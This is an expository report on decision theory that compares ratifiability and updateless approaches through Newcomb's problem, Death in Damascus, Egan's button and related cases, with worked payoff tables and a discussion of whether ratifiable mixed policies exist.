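# Ratifiable and updateless decisions: whether an agent must predict its own choice to find a stable one

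## Background: when a choice is evidence about the situation it is made in

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. In most textbook problems, the agent's situation doesn't depend on its choice, just as packing an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. In a smaller and far more disputed group of problems, somebody has already responded to the agent: a predictor has studied it, a copy of it faces the same choice in another room, or a rival has worked out what it will probably do. The agent's choice is then evidence about the situation it is in.

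This report examines two ideas about how to choose in such cases. Ratifiability requires that a choice still be best once the agent takes for granted that it will make that choice. In updateless decision theory, the agent compares complete plans of action, taking into account the effects of being predictable, and carries out the best one. Both ideas start from the ordinary theory of choice under uncertainty.

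### Expected utility

An option's expected utility is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and the ticket, Bangkok also has utility 3/4. The orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. In the cases below, dollars stand in for utility.

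The probability of an outcome can depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs to consider the probability of passing *if* he studies.

That "if" can mean "on the evidence that he studies" or "as an effect of his studying". These differ because one event can be evidence for another without causing it. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, the result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but does not cause it to. Which reading we use makes no difference for the student, but it does in other problems.

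### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the agent has also watched the predictor play a thousand earlier games and get every one right.

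| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over how to fill in the probabilities. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a formula for each:

EDT value of act a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

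CDT value of act a = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

Both sums run over the possible states s of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a when the state is s. P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of s given that the agent does a. P(s | do(a)) is the probability that s would have if the agent intervened to set its act to a, leaving everything the act does not cause unchanged.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. With these prizes, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

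The agent's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the box, so the causal formula does not use the predictor's accuracy. Let m be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m + $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever m is, so the agent can choose without forming an opinion about m. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, calls this probability only a "place-holder".

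One-boxers argue that people who take one box leave with $1 million, while people who take both leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that, given what is already in the boxes, every player would get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one.

Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) also have cases that support their view. In one that Yudkowsky describes, most people who chew gum carry a gene that makes fatal throat abscesses very likely. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. Chewing protects people in both groups, yet learning that a friend has started chewing gum is alarming, because it suggests that she has the gene. A rule of doing whatever would be the best news therefore seems to forbid chewing, even though it helps. According to the Stanford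 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the more popular view among theorists who distinguish it from evidential decision theory, but the argument over Newcomb's problem has gone on for more than fifty years.

A choice can be evidence about the situation it is made in even without a supernatural forecaster. Suppose two psychological twins in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each twin's choice is strong evidence about the other's but has no effect on it. Defecting is therefore better if a twin considers only what the choice causes, while cooperating is better if the twin also considers what the choice is evidence for. A twin can thus take the place of the predictor, as can anyone else whose behaviour tracks the agent's without causally depending on it.

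### Death in Damascus

Each theory gives a steady answer in Newcomb's problem, but in 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case where CDT does not. In their text, reproduced on the web page *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

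Gibbard and Harper add an appointment book, written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Death cannot change the entry now. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is strong evidence that he has picked the wrong one.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* puts numbers on the story. Survival is worth $1,000, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly.

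| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Under EDT, the man should clearly stay. Conditional on either choice, he dies, and fleeing also costs him a dollar.

Let x be the man's probability that he will stay. Death's forecast is perfect, so x is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, he holds that probability fixed while he compares his two acts. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − x), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × x − $1. If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so he should flee. But if this persuades him and he becomes 90% sure that he will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, so he should stay. Staying is better when x is below 0.5005 and fleeing is better when it is above, so whenever he becomes confident that he will choose one act,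 CDT recommends the other.

In Newcomb's problem, the unknown m added the same amount to both options and cancelled. Here x does not cancel, so a causal reasoner must assign a probability to his own choice before the theory yields any advice, and that advice then gives him a reason to revise the probability. Philosophers disagree about how much this counts against CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a sign that the theory needs extending rather than as a refutation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* is harsher, and argues that CDT is flawed because it sometimes has the man pay a dollar to flee when he knows he will die wherever he goes.

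### Acts, policies and what a predictor reads

So far the options have been acts, such as staying, fleeing or picking up a box. A policy is more general. It gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every observation the agent might make. A full policy for the man in Damascus covers the day Death speaks to him and the days Death does not. Others can respond to any part of a policy, including parts the agent never uses. For example, if Death warns only people whom a warning will not save, then what the man would do if warned helps determine whether Death warns him.

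In Newcomb's problem, the agent can make only one observation (two boxes, as described), so a policy is a single number, the probability of one-boxing. The policy is pure if that number is 0 or 1 and mixed if it is in between, in which case the agent uses a coin or other random device to choose.

In an endnote, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls this stipulation odd and compares it to a rule that penalises anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. Once the agent may randomise, "predictor" becomes ambiguous. A predictor might foresee the final act, including the result of any coin toss, or it might know only the probabilities that the agent uses. If the agent gives each act an even chance, the second kind of predictor will match the act only half the time, even if it has read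 the agent's mind perfectly.

Suppose the man in Damascus tosses a fair coin to choose his city. If Death foresees how the coin lands, the man is certain to die. If Death knows only that he will toss it, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, whichever city is written in Death's book. In a 2014 variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a merchant sells the man a coin that even Death cannot predict. Lu objects that a story in which a near-infallible forecaster cannot predict a coin toss is incomplete until someone explains how the forecasting works. That seems fair, and the distinction between the two kinds of predictor provides the explanation, since Death may have studied the man's reasoning thoroughly and still know nothing about the coin.

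In Newcomb's problem, the same ambiguity does not affect the average payoff. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 1/2. If the predictor foresees the toss, the agent gets $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500,500. If the predictor knows only the probability, and fills the box with probability 1/2, all four cells of the payoff table are equally likely, and the average is again $500,500. The averages match because the payoff is a sum, the contents of the opaque box plus $1,000 for taking both boxes, and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. In the Damascus problem, the man survives only if his location differs from Death's, so his chance of survival does depend on how the two are correlated.

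Predictors that read probabilities can also be unreliable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses one that predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing and α is the predictor's accuracy, between 0.5 and 1. This equals p when α = 1, but when α = 0.5 it is 1/2 for every policy, so the prediction is worthless. According to the paper, with $10 in the opaque box, the best policy changes from two-boxing to one-boxing as accuracy rises past about 0.55.

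### What the agent follows and what others foresaw

In both stories, we can distinguish the policy the agent follows from the policy the predictor responded to. Let V(q, p) be the expected payoff of following policy q when predictors, copies and other responders have reacted to policy p. If the forecast was right, q and p are the same policy, but V still needs separate arguments for them because a causal reasoner wants to know what would happen if it departed from the forecast.

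Take a predictor in Newcomb's problem that reads the agent's probabilities perfectly and fills the opaque box with probability p. With q and p both standing for probabilities of one-boxing,

V(q, p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − q).

| Policy followed | Foreseen: p = 1 | Foreseen: p = 1/2 | Foreseen: p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (always one-box) | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| q = 1/2 | $1,000,500 | $500,500 | $500 |
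| q = 0 (always two-box) | $1,001,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Moving down a column changes the agent's choice but not the forecast. The bottom entry is the largest in every column, which is the two-boxer's argument. Moving along the diagonal from top left to bottom right changes both the choice and the forecast. The largest entry on that diagonal is the first, $1,000,000, which is the one-boxer's argument.

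The two comparisons are easy to confuse. *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, a post on Death in Damascus, withdrew its analysis because it had set the agent's probability equal to the predictor's and then looked for the maximum, when the theory it was studying required finding the maximum first and then equating the two. In Newcomb's problem, the order of these steps determines the answer. If the agent's probability of one-boxing, q, is first set equal to the predictor's, p, the payoff is $1,000 + $999,000 × p, which rises with p, so the agent should one-box. If p is instead held fixed while q varies, the payoff falls by $1,000 as q goes from 0 to 1, so the agent should two-box.

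For Death in Damascus, let q and p be probabilities of staying, and let Death know the probabilities but not the toss. Then

V(q, p) = $1,000 × [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p] − $1 × (1 − q).

If Death foresaw staying (p = 1), the best q is 0, worth $999. If he foresaw fleeing (p = 0), the best q is 1, worth $1,000. Neither pure policy is best when Death has foreseen it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better in every column of the table, so a two-boxer can choose without knowing which column is the true one. The man in Damascus does need to know which column he is in, and that is a fact about his own policy.

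He could look for a ratifiable policy, meaning a policy p that is a best one to follow when others have foreseen p. Or he could compare only the diagonal values V(p, p), the value of following each policy when others have foreseen it, and choose the policy with the largest, as in updateless decision theory. Must an agent find a ratifiable policy, and if so, must it observe or predict itself to find one?

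## Ratifiability: a choice that is still best once it is taken for granted

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 to repair his own theory. The first edition of his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) had set out the standard version of EDT, which makes no reference to causes. Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that this theory sometimes favours the wrong act. He thought a rational agent would take both boxes, and he hoped to get that answer by adding one more test to EDT, still without referring to causes.

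### Deciding on an act and performing it

*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) quotes Jeffrey's definition, under which a decision is ratifiable if the chosen act is the most desirable by the probabilities the agent thinks he would have "if he finally decided to perform that act".

The definition separates deciding on an act from performing it. The agent supposes that it has finally decided on A, works out what it would then believe, and uses those beliefs to compare performing A with performing each alternative. The decision is ratifiable if no alternative is better than performing A. The comparison requires some chance that the agent will decide on one act and perform another, perhaps because its hand slips. Without that chance, performing an alternative has probability zero given the decision, and EDT does not define a value for it.

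Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate, and the agent occasionally slips and performs an act it did not decide on. These slips are rare and independent of what is in the opaque box. An agent that has decided to one-box is 99% sure that the box is full, and stays 99% sure if its hand slips and it takes both. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both $991,000, so the decision to one-box is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to two-box thinks the box has a 1% chance of being full. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both $11,000, so the decision to two-box is ratifiable. EDT with the extra test thus recommends two-boxing without referring to causation.

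The trick depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees the final act, including any slips, then one-boxing is still strong evidence of a full box, even for an agent that has decided to two-box. That agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so its decision is not ratifiable, while a decision to one-box is. Skyrms notes that Jeffrey reported a version of this difficulty in his second edition. In that version, by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its clone, and the correlation between them outlasts the decision. The two-boxer's own argument, that the money is already in the box or not, does not depend on whether the predictor foresees slips.

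Jeffrey later gave up the test. He remarks in a note in *Decision* that the criterion "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he had come to doubt that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, because the agent in them seems to be finding out what it is already committed to.

### The causal definition

Skyrms gives a definition that does not need slips. Let the states K be possible ways for the world to be that the agent's act does not influence, such as a full box and an empty one. Then

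U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

is the expected utility of doing B, using the probabilities the agent would have for the states if it learned that it does A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

A policy p is ratifiable if V(p, p) ≥ V(q, p) for every policy q. In a payoff table like those for Newcomb's problem, a pure policy is ratifiable when the diagonal entry in its column is the largest in that column.

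Skyrms points out that U(A | A) is also the value EDT gives to A. EDT therefore compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), while ratifiability compares it with U(B | A).

Applying the definition requires a causal judgment about which features of the world the act does not affect. Skyrms concludes that EDT therefore still needs the notion of cause, and that anyone who has made this judgment can find the right act more simply by using CDT. He finds ratifiability interesting for other reasons, chiefly because it brings the notion of equilibrium from game theory into individual choice.

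Other philosophers reached much the same definition. Wlodek Rabinowicz (1985) set out to explain and question Jeffrey's principle, and Skyrms reports that Rabinowicz later called the causal notion "stability". Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalised Jeffrey's version and then derived the same structure more directly from the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted otherwise. Shin found that Jeffrey's kind of decision theory and CDT coincide under certain restrictions on those beliefs.

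Ratifiability and EDT do not always agree. In a case Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a perfect predictor rewards the agent for doing the act it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent gets 0 for doing the act the demon did not predict. EDT recommends the second act. But an agent already confident that it will do the first act has no causal reason to change, since changing would probably earn it nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, so the ratifiability test cannot choose between them.

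### The ratifiable solution of Newcomb's problem

For a predictor that fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own chance of one-boxing, the payoff was

V(q, p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − q).

Two-boxing for certain is the best reply whatever p is, so p = 0 is the only policy that is a best reply to itself, and therefore the only ratifiable one. It yields V(0, 0) = $1,000.

Randomising does not help, because with the prediction held fixed, an agent that one-boxes with probability p would gain $1,000 × p by switching to two-boxing. Certain one-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, since switching would gain $1,000, even though V(1, 1) is $1,000,000. The only ratifiable policy is certain two-boxing (p = 0), which has the lowest V(p, p) because V(p, p) rises with p.

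The predictor's accuracy does not affect this result. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* works through a version with an 80% reliable predictor, in which the agent may take or refuse a visible $1,000. If we suppose the agent refuses, refusing is worth $800,000 and taking is worth $801,000. If we suppose it takes the money, refusing is worth $200,000 and taking is worth $201,000. Taking the money is worth $1,000 more in both cases.

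A one-boxer will see this as a counterexample to ratifiability. A two-boxer will reply that an agent facing an empty box could never have had more than $1,000. Newcomb's problem can't settle whether rational choices must be ratifiable, because people's views on that requirement depend on whether they favor taking one box or two.

### The argument for requiring ratifiability

Gallow expresses the intuition behind ratifiability in terms of permission. If a theory permits an act but withdraws the permission as soon as the agent uses it, the agent never really had permission. Joyce (2009) makes a similar point about regret, that once an agent has chosen an unratifiable act, carrying it out seems foolish to the agent.

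1. An agent should act on all the evidence it has when it acts.
2. When it acts, its evidence includes what it has decided to do.
3. Given its evidence, it should do whatever has the best expected effects, holding fixed what it cannot influence.
4. So it is rational to perform an act only if that act has the best expected effects given that the agent has decided on it.

In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) calls the resulting rule, never to choose an unratifiable act, "principled ratificationism".

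An agent should ordinarily use all its evidence. In the classic theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, because an agent that has looked at the evidence can still do whatever it would have done without looking. This guarantee can fail under CDT when looking is itself evidence. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that principled ratificationism does better than CDT here.

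His example simplifies one by Patrick Maher. A psychologist called Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. It gains 1 unit of utility if it bets and is right, and loses 2 if it bets and is wrong. Before deciding whether to bet, it may look in the white box without losing any utility. Finkelstein has predicted whether it will look, and if he predicted that it would, he placed the coin in the black box heads up.

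Suppose the agent's looking makes heads 60% likely. Half the time, what it sees raises that probability to 0.8 and it bets. Otherwise the probability falls to 0.4 and it declines. On the supposition that it looks, looking is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.2, whereas without looking it would have declined the bet and got 0. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves, on assumptions that include rational learning and correct foresight of one's later choice, that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable, so principled ratificationism never forbids it.

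CDT sometimes does. Suppose that the agent now gives heads a probability of 0.5, but that looking would make heads 90% likely, with the exact figure ending up at 0.95 or 0.85 depending on what it sees. It would then bet whatever it saw. By its present probabilities, that bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so CDT advises it not to look. (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's own figure for this case is −0.777, but it relies on later probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which cannot average 0.9.)

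He also argues that *not* looking can be unratifiable, but his example is flawed. In it, looking raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, while not looking leaves it at 0.5. That is impossible for an agent that might do either, since the initial 0.5 has to be an average of the two figures. If looking and not looking are equally likely, then not looking lowers the probability to 0.4, and with the paper's other numbers not looking is ratifiable after all. So the result establishes that ratificationists may always accept free evidence, but this example does not show that they must.

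A more basic objection to using all one's evidence is that other agents may have foreseen this policy and may have arranged for anyone who follows it to do worse. Updateless decision theory starts from this objection.

At the start of deliberation, the agent's decision is not part of its evidence, because it has not decided yet. Supposing that it will do A is not the same as learning that it will. A defender of CDT can therefore say that the theory correctly evaluates acts by what the agent believes now. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* gives roughly this reply, arguing that critics judge CDT's advice using a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses. But the paper concedes that unratifiable advice creates a problem about intentions. To decide is to form an intention, and an agent has not settled anything if it would drop that intention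 on noticing it.

The concession doesn't seem to me to depend on any special theory of choice, because the argument needs only a gap between deciding and acting. The man in Damascus, for example, can reconsider during his camel ride. Where there is no gap, the evidence comes too late to use, and the argument is weaker. The philosopher Ellery Eells raised a different doubt, that an agent aware of its own motives may already have the evidence before it decides.

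Skyrms proves an exact link between evidence and ratifiability. Suppose an agent will receive some information, update on it and then do whatever has the best expected effects. Suppose it also knows all this in advance, including how it will break ties. For any act A that it might do, learning "I will do A" amounts to learning that it has received one of the pieces of information that lead to A. A is best given each of those pieces, so it is also best given only that one of them has arrived, which makes A ratifiable. The agent can therefore be sure beforehand that it will do something ratifiable, even if its "information" comes only from thinking. But this assumes a lot of self-knowledge, and Skyrms observes that no agent can have it in a problem without a ratifiable act.

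An evidentialist will deny that the agent should compare expected effects. EDT already treats the choice as evidence, because it evaluates each act conditional on that act's being performed, and its verdict does not change as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. An evidentialist can accept that agents should use all their evidence, including their own decisions, and still take one box.

The argument therefore has force mainly against orthodox causal theorists. They already think that agents should compare expected effects and not ignore evidence, so they need a reason for setting aside the evidence that a decision provides. Even for them, the argument only shows what is wrong with carrying out an unratifiable decision, and the agent may have nothing better to decide on.

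### Egan's button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described an agent that can press a button to kill all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but it would much rather live among them than die. It is fairly confident that it is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Given the agent's initial beliefs, pressing has better expected effects than refraining, so CDT recommends it. But deciding to press gives the agent strong evidence that it is a psychopath and is about to kill itself, so pressing is not ratifiable. Refraining is not ratifiable either, because an agent that has decided to refrain remains confident that it is not a psychopath, and so expects pressing to do some good at little risk.

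Joyce gives numbers for a companion case, in which a brain lesion both inclines people to shoot an enemy and spoils their aim. Refraining is worth 0, and shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it. The probability of having the lesion is 0.75 if the agent shoots and 0.125 if it refrains. An agent that has decided to shoot values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5 and would rather refrain. An agent that has decided to refrain values shooting at 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5 and would rather shoot.

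Principled ratificationism forbids both options in each of these cases. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz counts this against the rule, because leaving the button alone seems better than pressing it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that the agent cannot rationally decide either way, and suggests that it should stay undecided. That is a coherent view of what the agent should think, but an undecided agent will still either press the button or not.

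### When the only ratifiable option is a poor one

A problem with exactly one ratifiable option can be a stronger objection to ratificationism than a problem with none. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz credits this objection to a 1984 book by Skyrms and illustrates it with two opaque boxes, one black and one white. If a very reliable predictor foresaw the agent opening the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she foresaw the agent opening the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Neither choice is ratifiable, because an agent who expects to open one box should expect the other to hold more.

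Now suppose the agent can also open neither box and receive one cent, and that the predictor left both boxes empty if she foresaw this. Opening neither is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided on it expects both boxes to be empty. No other option is ratifiable, even though the agent could count on at least a dollar by opening either box.

The same structure appears in the following table, where the amounts are larger.

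| | Foreseen: D | Foreseen: A | Foreseen: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do D | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Do A | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Do C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the predictor foresaw D, A yields 10 more than D. If the predictor foresaw A, D yields 10 more than A. C is the only pure option that is best when the predictor foresaw it, so an agent that must choose a ratifiable pure option does C and gets a payoff of 5, although either of the others would have given it 90. A ratificationist can insist that an agent that does D is making a mistake, since A would have yielded 100. But an agent that does C to avoid losing that 10 gets 85 less than it would have by doing D.

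Randomising changes the picture. Suppose that the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not how its coin will land, and that the agent mixes D and A evenly. D and A are then each worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, and C is worth 0. Nothing beats the even mix, so it is ratifiable, and it pays 95. (There is one more ratifiable policy, which does C with probability 95/99 and splits the rest evenly between D and A. It is worth only about 4.8.)

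Schwarz suggests a solution along these lines, in which an agent really chooses a state of mind, and being undecided to a given degree is one of the states available. Indecision then works like a mixed policy. In his first example, an agent in the ratifiable state has about one chance in a thousand of opening the black box rather than the white one. That state is worth about $999 if the predictor foresees only the probabilities. When several states are ratifiable, the agent should choose the one with the highest value conditional on being chosen. In the table above, that is the even mix of D and A.

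This answers the objection for an agent that isn't penalised for indecision. Schwarz himself wonders what to say if the predictor does penalise it. The solution also fails if the predictor can foresee how the coin lands. Against such a predictor the even mix yields only 90, while choosing D outright, with the forecasts left as they are, would yield 95 on average, so the mix is no longer ratifiable. For an agent in that position, or one that has to pick a pure option, C is still the only ratifiable choice and still a bad one, so I would not trust any rule that recommends it.

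### Lexical and graded ratifiability

Several philosophers have tried to keep the appeal of ratifiability without making it an absolute requirement. Lexical ratificationism, which Egan considered, ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, so it can recommend an option even when none is ratifiable. If it ranks the unratifiable options by V(p, p), for instance, it recommends not pressing the button. But it still puts C first in the table with D, A and C. Egan rejected the rule because of a similar three-option case.

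Graded ratifiability, which David Barnett defended in 2022, is a more thorough revision. It measures how far an option is from being ratifiable. With two options, A and B, the score of A is V(A, A) − V(B, A), the amount by which A beats B supposing the agent does A. The agent takes the option with the higher score. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, defends a similar theory, in which the only news the agent considers is an act's news about whether that act would make things better or worse.

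In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +$1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000, so the graded rule recommends two-boxing. In the Damascus problem, staying scores $0 − $999 = −$999 and fleeing scores −$1 − $1,000 = −$1,001, so the man stays and saves $1. Pressing Egan's button scores very badly because an agent that presses it expects to die, while refraining forgoes only a modest benefit. The rule also gives the right answer for the table if we compare the options in pairs. D and A each score 90 against C, while C scores only 4 against either, so C comes last.

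The graded rule's result in Joyce's shooting case is harder to accept. Shooting scores −5 and refraining −7.5, so the agent should shoot, even though it will then expect to miss. Whether the rule matches intuition in such cases depends on the size of the stakes.

When both options are ratifiable, the revised rules can disagree with each other. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has foreseen the player's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, Up is clearly better. After tails, the player's expected payoffs are these:

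| | Foreseen: Up after tails | Foreseen: Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Announce Up | 34 | 40 |
| Announce Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT recommends Down because 44 is more than 34. The causal theories of Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson also recommend Down. The graded rule recommends Up, which scores 34 − 22 = 12, while Down scores 44 − 40 = 4. The graded rule does much better over the whole game. A player who always announces Up tells the demon nothing about the coin and averages 127, while a player who announces Down after tails reveals how it landed and averages 42.

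Weatherson does not conclude that the graded rule is correct. Most of the 127 comes from a prize of 400 for fooling the demon after heads. If the prize were 50, the player who always announces Up would average 39.5 and come out behind, even though each rule's advice would be the same as before. He takes this to show that both causal and evidential theorists should be wary of arguing for a theory on the grounds that it makes its followers richer. One-boxers argue this way when they complain that the ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem earns only $1,000, so his example weakens that complaint too.

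Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability can forbid an agent from choosing the option it knows is best. For example, in Weatherson's table, a player who is going to announce Down after tails can be almost certain that the demon predicted it, and so knows that Down will pay 44 while Up would pay 40. The graded rule still recommends Up. Principled ratificationism permits Down because Down is ratifiable here.

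### Stability and the Sure Thing Principle

These rules all give advice that does not change as the agent makes up its mind. Gallow calls a decision theory stable if its ranking of the options depends only on the value of each act in each state and on the probability of each state given each act. The agent's current opinion about what it will do does not affect the ranking. EDT is stable in this sense, but orthodox CDT isn't.

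Gallow illustrates the trouble with instability using three doors. Door P is certain to pay $100 and door X is certain to lose $100. Door Q holds $101 if a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. According to CDT, an agent that happens to be nearly sure it will choose X should choose Q, but if it does, Q will be empty because the predictor will have foreseen that choice.

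Gallow then proves that no stable theory satisfies a causal form of Savage's Sure Thing Principle, given two mild assumptions. The principle says that if the agent's choice does not affect whether an event E occurs, and options A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then the agent can compare A and B only on the supposition that E is true. For example, someone betting on whether the world will end tonight can ignore the case in which it does, since nobody will collect. The first assumption is that an option is irrational if everything it could yield is worse than anything the alternatives could yield. The second is that, for a risk-neutral agent, only the expected value of each act conditional on each choice matters.

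His proof uses a problem that we can describe with two boxes, A and B. The agent takes one box, and a perfect predictor puts a prize worth 1 in the box it foresaw the agent would not take. But one time in ten, the prize goes in A whatever the agent does.

| | Given that the agent takes A | Given that the agent takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of B | 0.9 | 0 |

When the one-in-ten exception occurs, A is the better choice. Otherwise, A and B are symmetrical, so a stable theory must count them as equally rational. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is therefore more rational than B overall.

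The principle also implies that rescaling one column of the table doesn't change which option is rational. We can add a state in which every act has the same fixed value, and which can occur only if the agent is going to take A. The agent can ignore this state under the principle, but adding it moves both entries in the first column closer to the fixed value. By adding and removing such states, we can add any number to a column or multiply it by any positive number.

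Subtracting 0.1 from both entries in the first column and then dividing them by 0.8 turns them into 0 and 1. The table is now symmetrical between A and B, so the two options are equally rational. But A was supposed to be more rational than B, so no stable theory can meet all the conditions.

Gallow also proves a version for a weaker principle, which applies only when A and B have exactly the same outcome if E is false. This proof instead assumes that the agent may ignore an option that is sure to be worse than all the others. CDT violates this assumption in the case of the three doors, where an agent following CDT would choose Q if X is available but P if X is removed.

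Stable theories can break the principle at different points in the proof. Gallow's sample theory permits any option the agent might take in some equilibrium, a state of belief in which every option it might take is among the best. It permits both A and B in the original problem, so it never ranks A higher. The graded rule does rank A higher, scoring it −0.8 against −1 for B, but it produces a tie in the rescaled table. A supporter of graded ratifiability can reasonably reply that the rule was meant to measure how much an agent would lose by its choice, and that rescaling a column changes that amount. Giving up this form of the Sure Thing Principle seems to me a smaller loss than accepting C in the earlier table, but a causal theorist can keep the principle by tolerating advice that changes during deliberation.

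## Whether a ratifiable policy exists, and how deliberation can reach one

Advice that changes during deliberation may still settle if a ratifiable policy exists. There may be no ratifiable pure policy. In the Damascus problem, a man who keeps replacing his policy with the best reply to it will alternate between staying and fleeing forever. Mixed policies lie between these two pure ones, and one of them is a fixed point.

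### A mixed policy for Damascus

Suppose survival has a utility of 100 and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 10. Let p now be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo. Suppose Death also waits there with probability p but draws independently, as if he had copied the man's weighted coin and tossed the copy.

Staying in Damascus saves the man if Death is in Aleppo, so it is worth 100p. Going to Aleppo saves him if Death is in Damascus, so it is worth 100(1 − p) − 10 = 90 − 100p. The two are equally good when

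90 − 100p = 100p, which gives p = 0.45.

At p = 0.45 each city is worth 45, and so is any mix of them. The man cannot gain by dropping this policy for another, so it is ratifiable. No other policy is, because for any other p one city is strictly better and he would gain by going there for certain. (He could do very slightly better with another mix if Death's probabilities changed along with his own, a comparison that belongs to updateless decision theory.)

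In this solution, Death waits in Damascus 55% of the time and in Aleppo 45% of the time, so the man's chance of survival is ten percentage points higher in Aleppo. That advantage is worth 10, which equals the cost of the journey, so he is indifferent between the two cities.

### The fixed-point argument

Halpern's *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018) proves that any problem with finitely many acts and states has a ratifiable policy if two conditions on randomising hold. The proof uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941.

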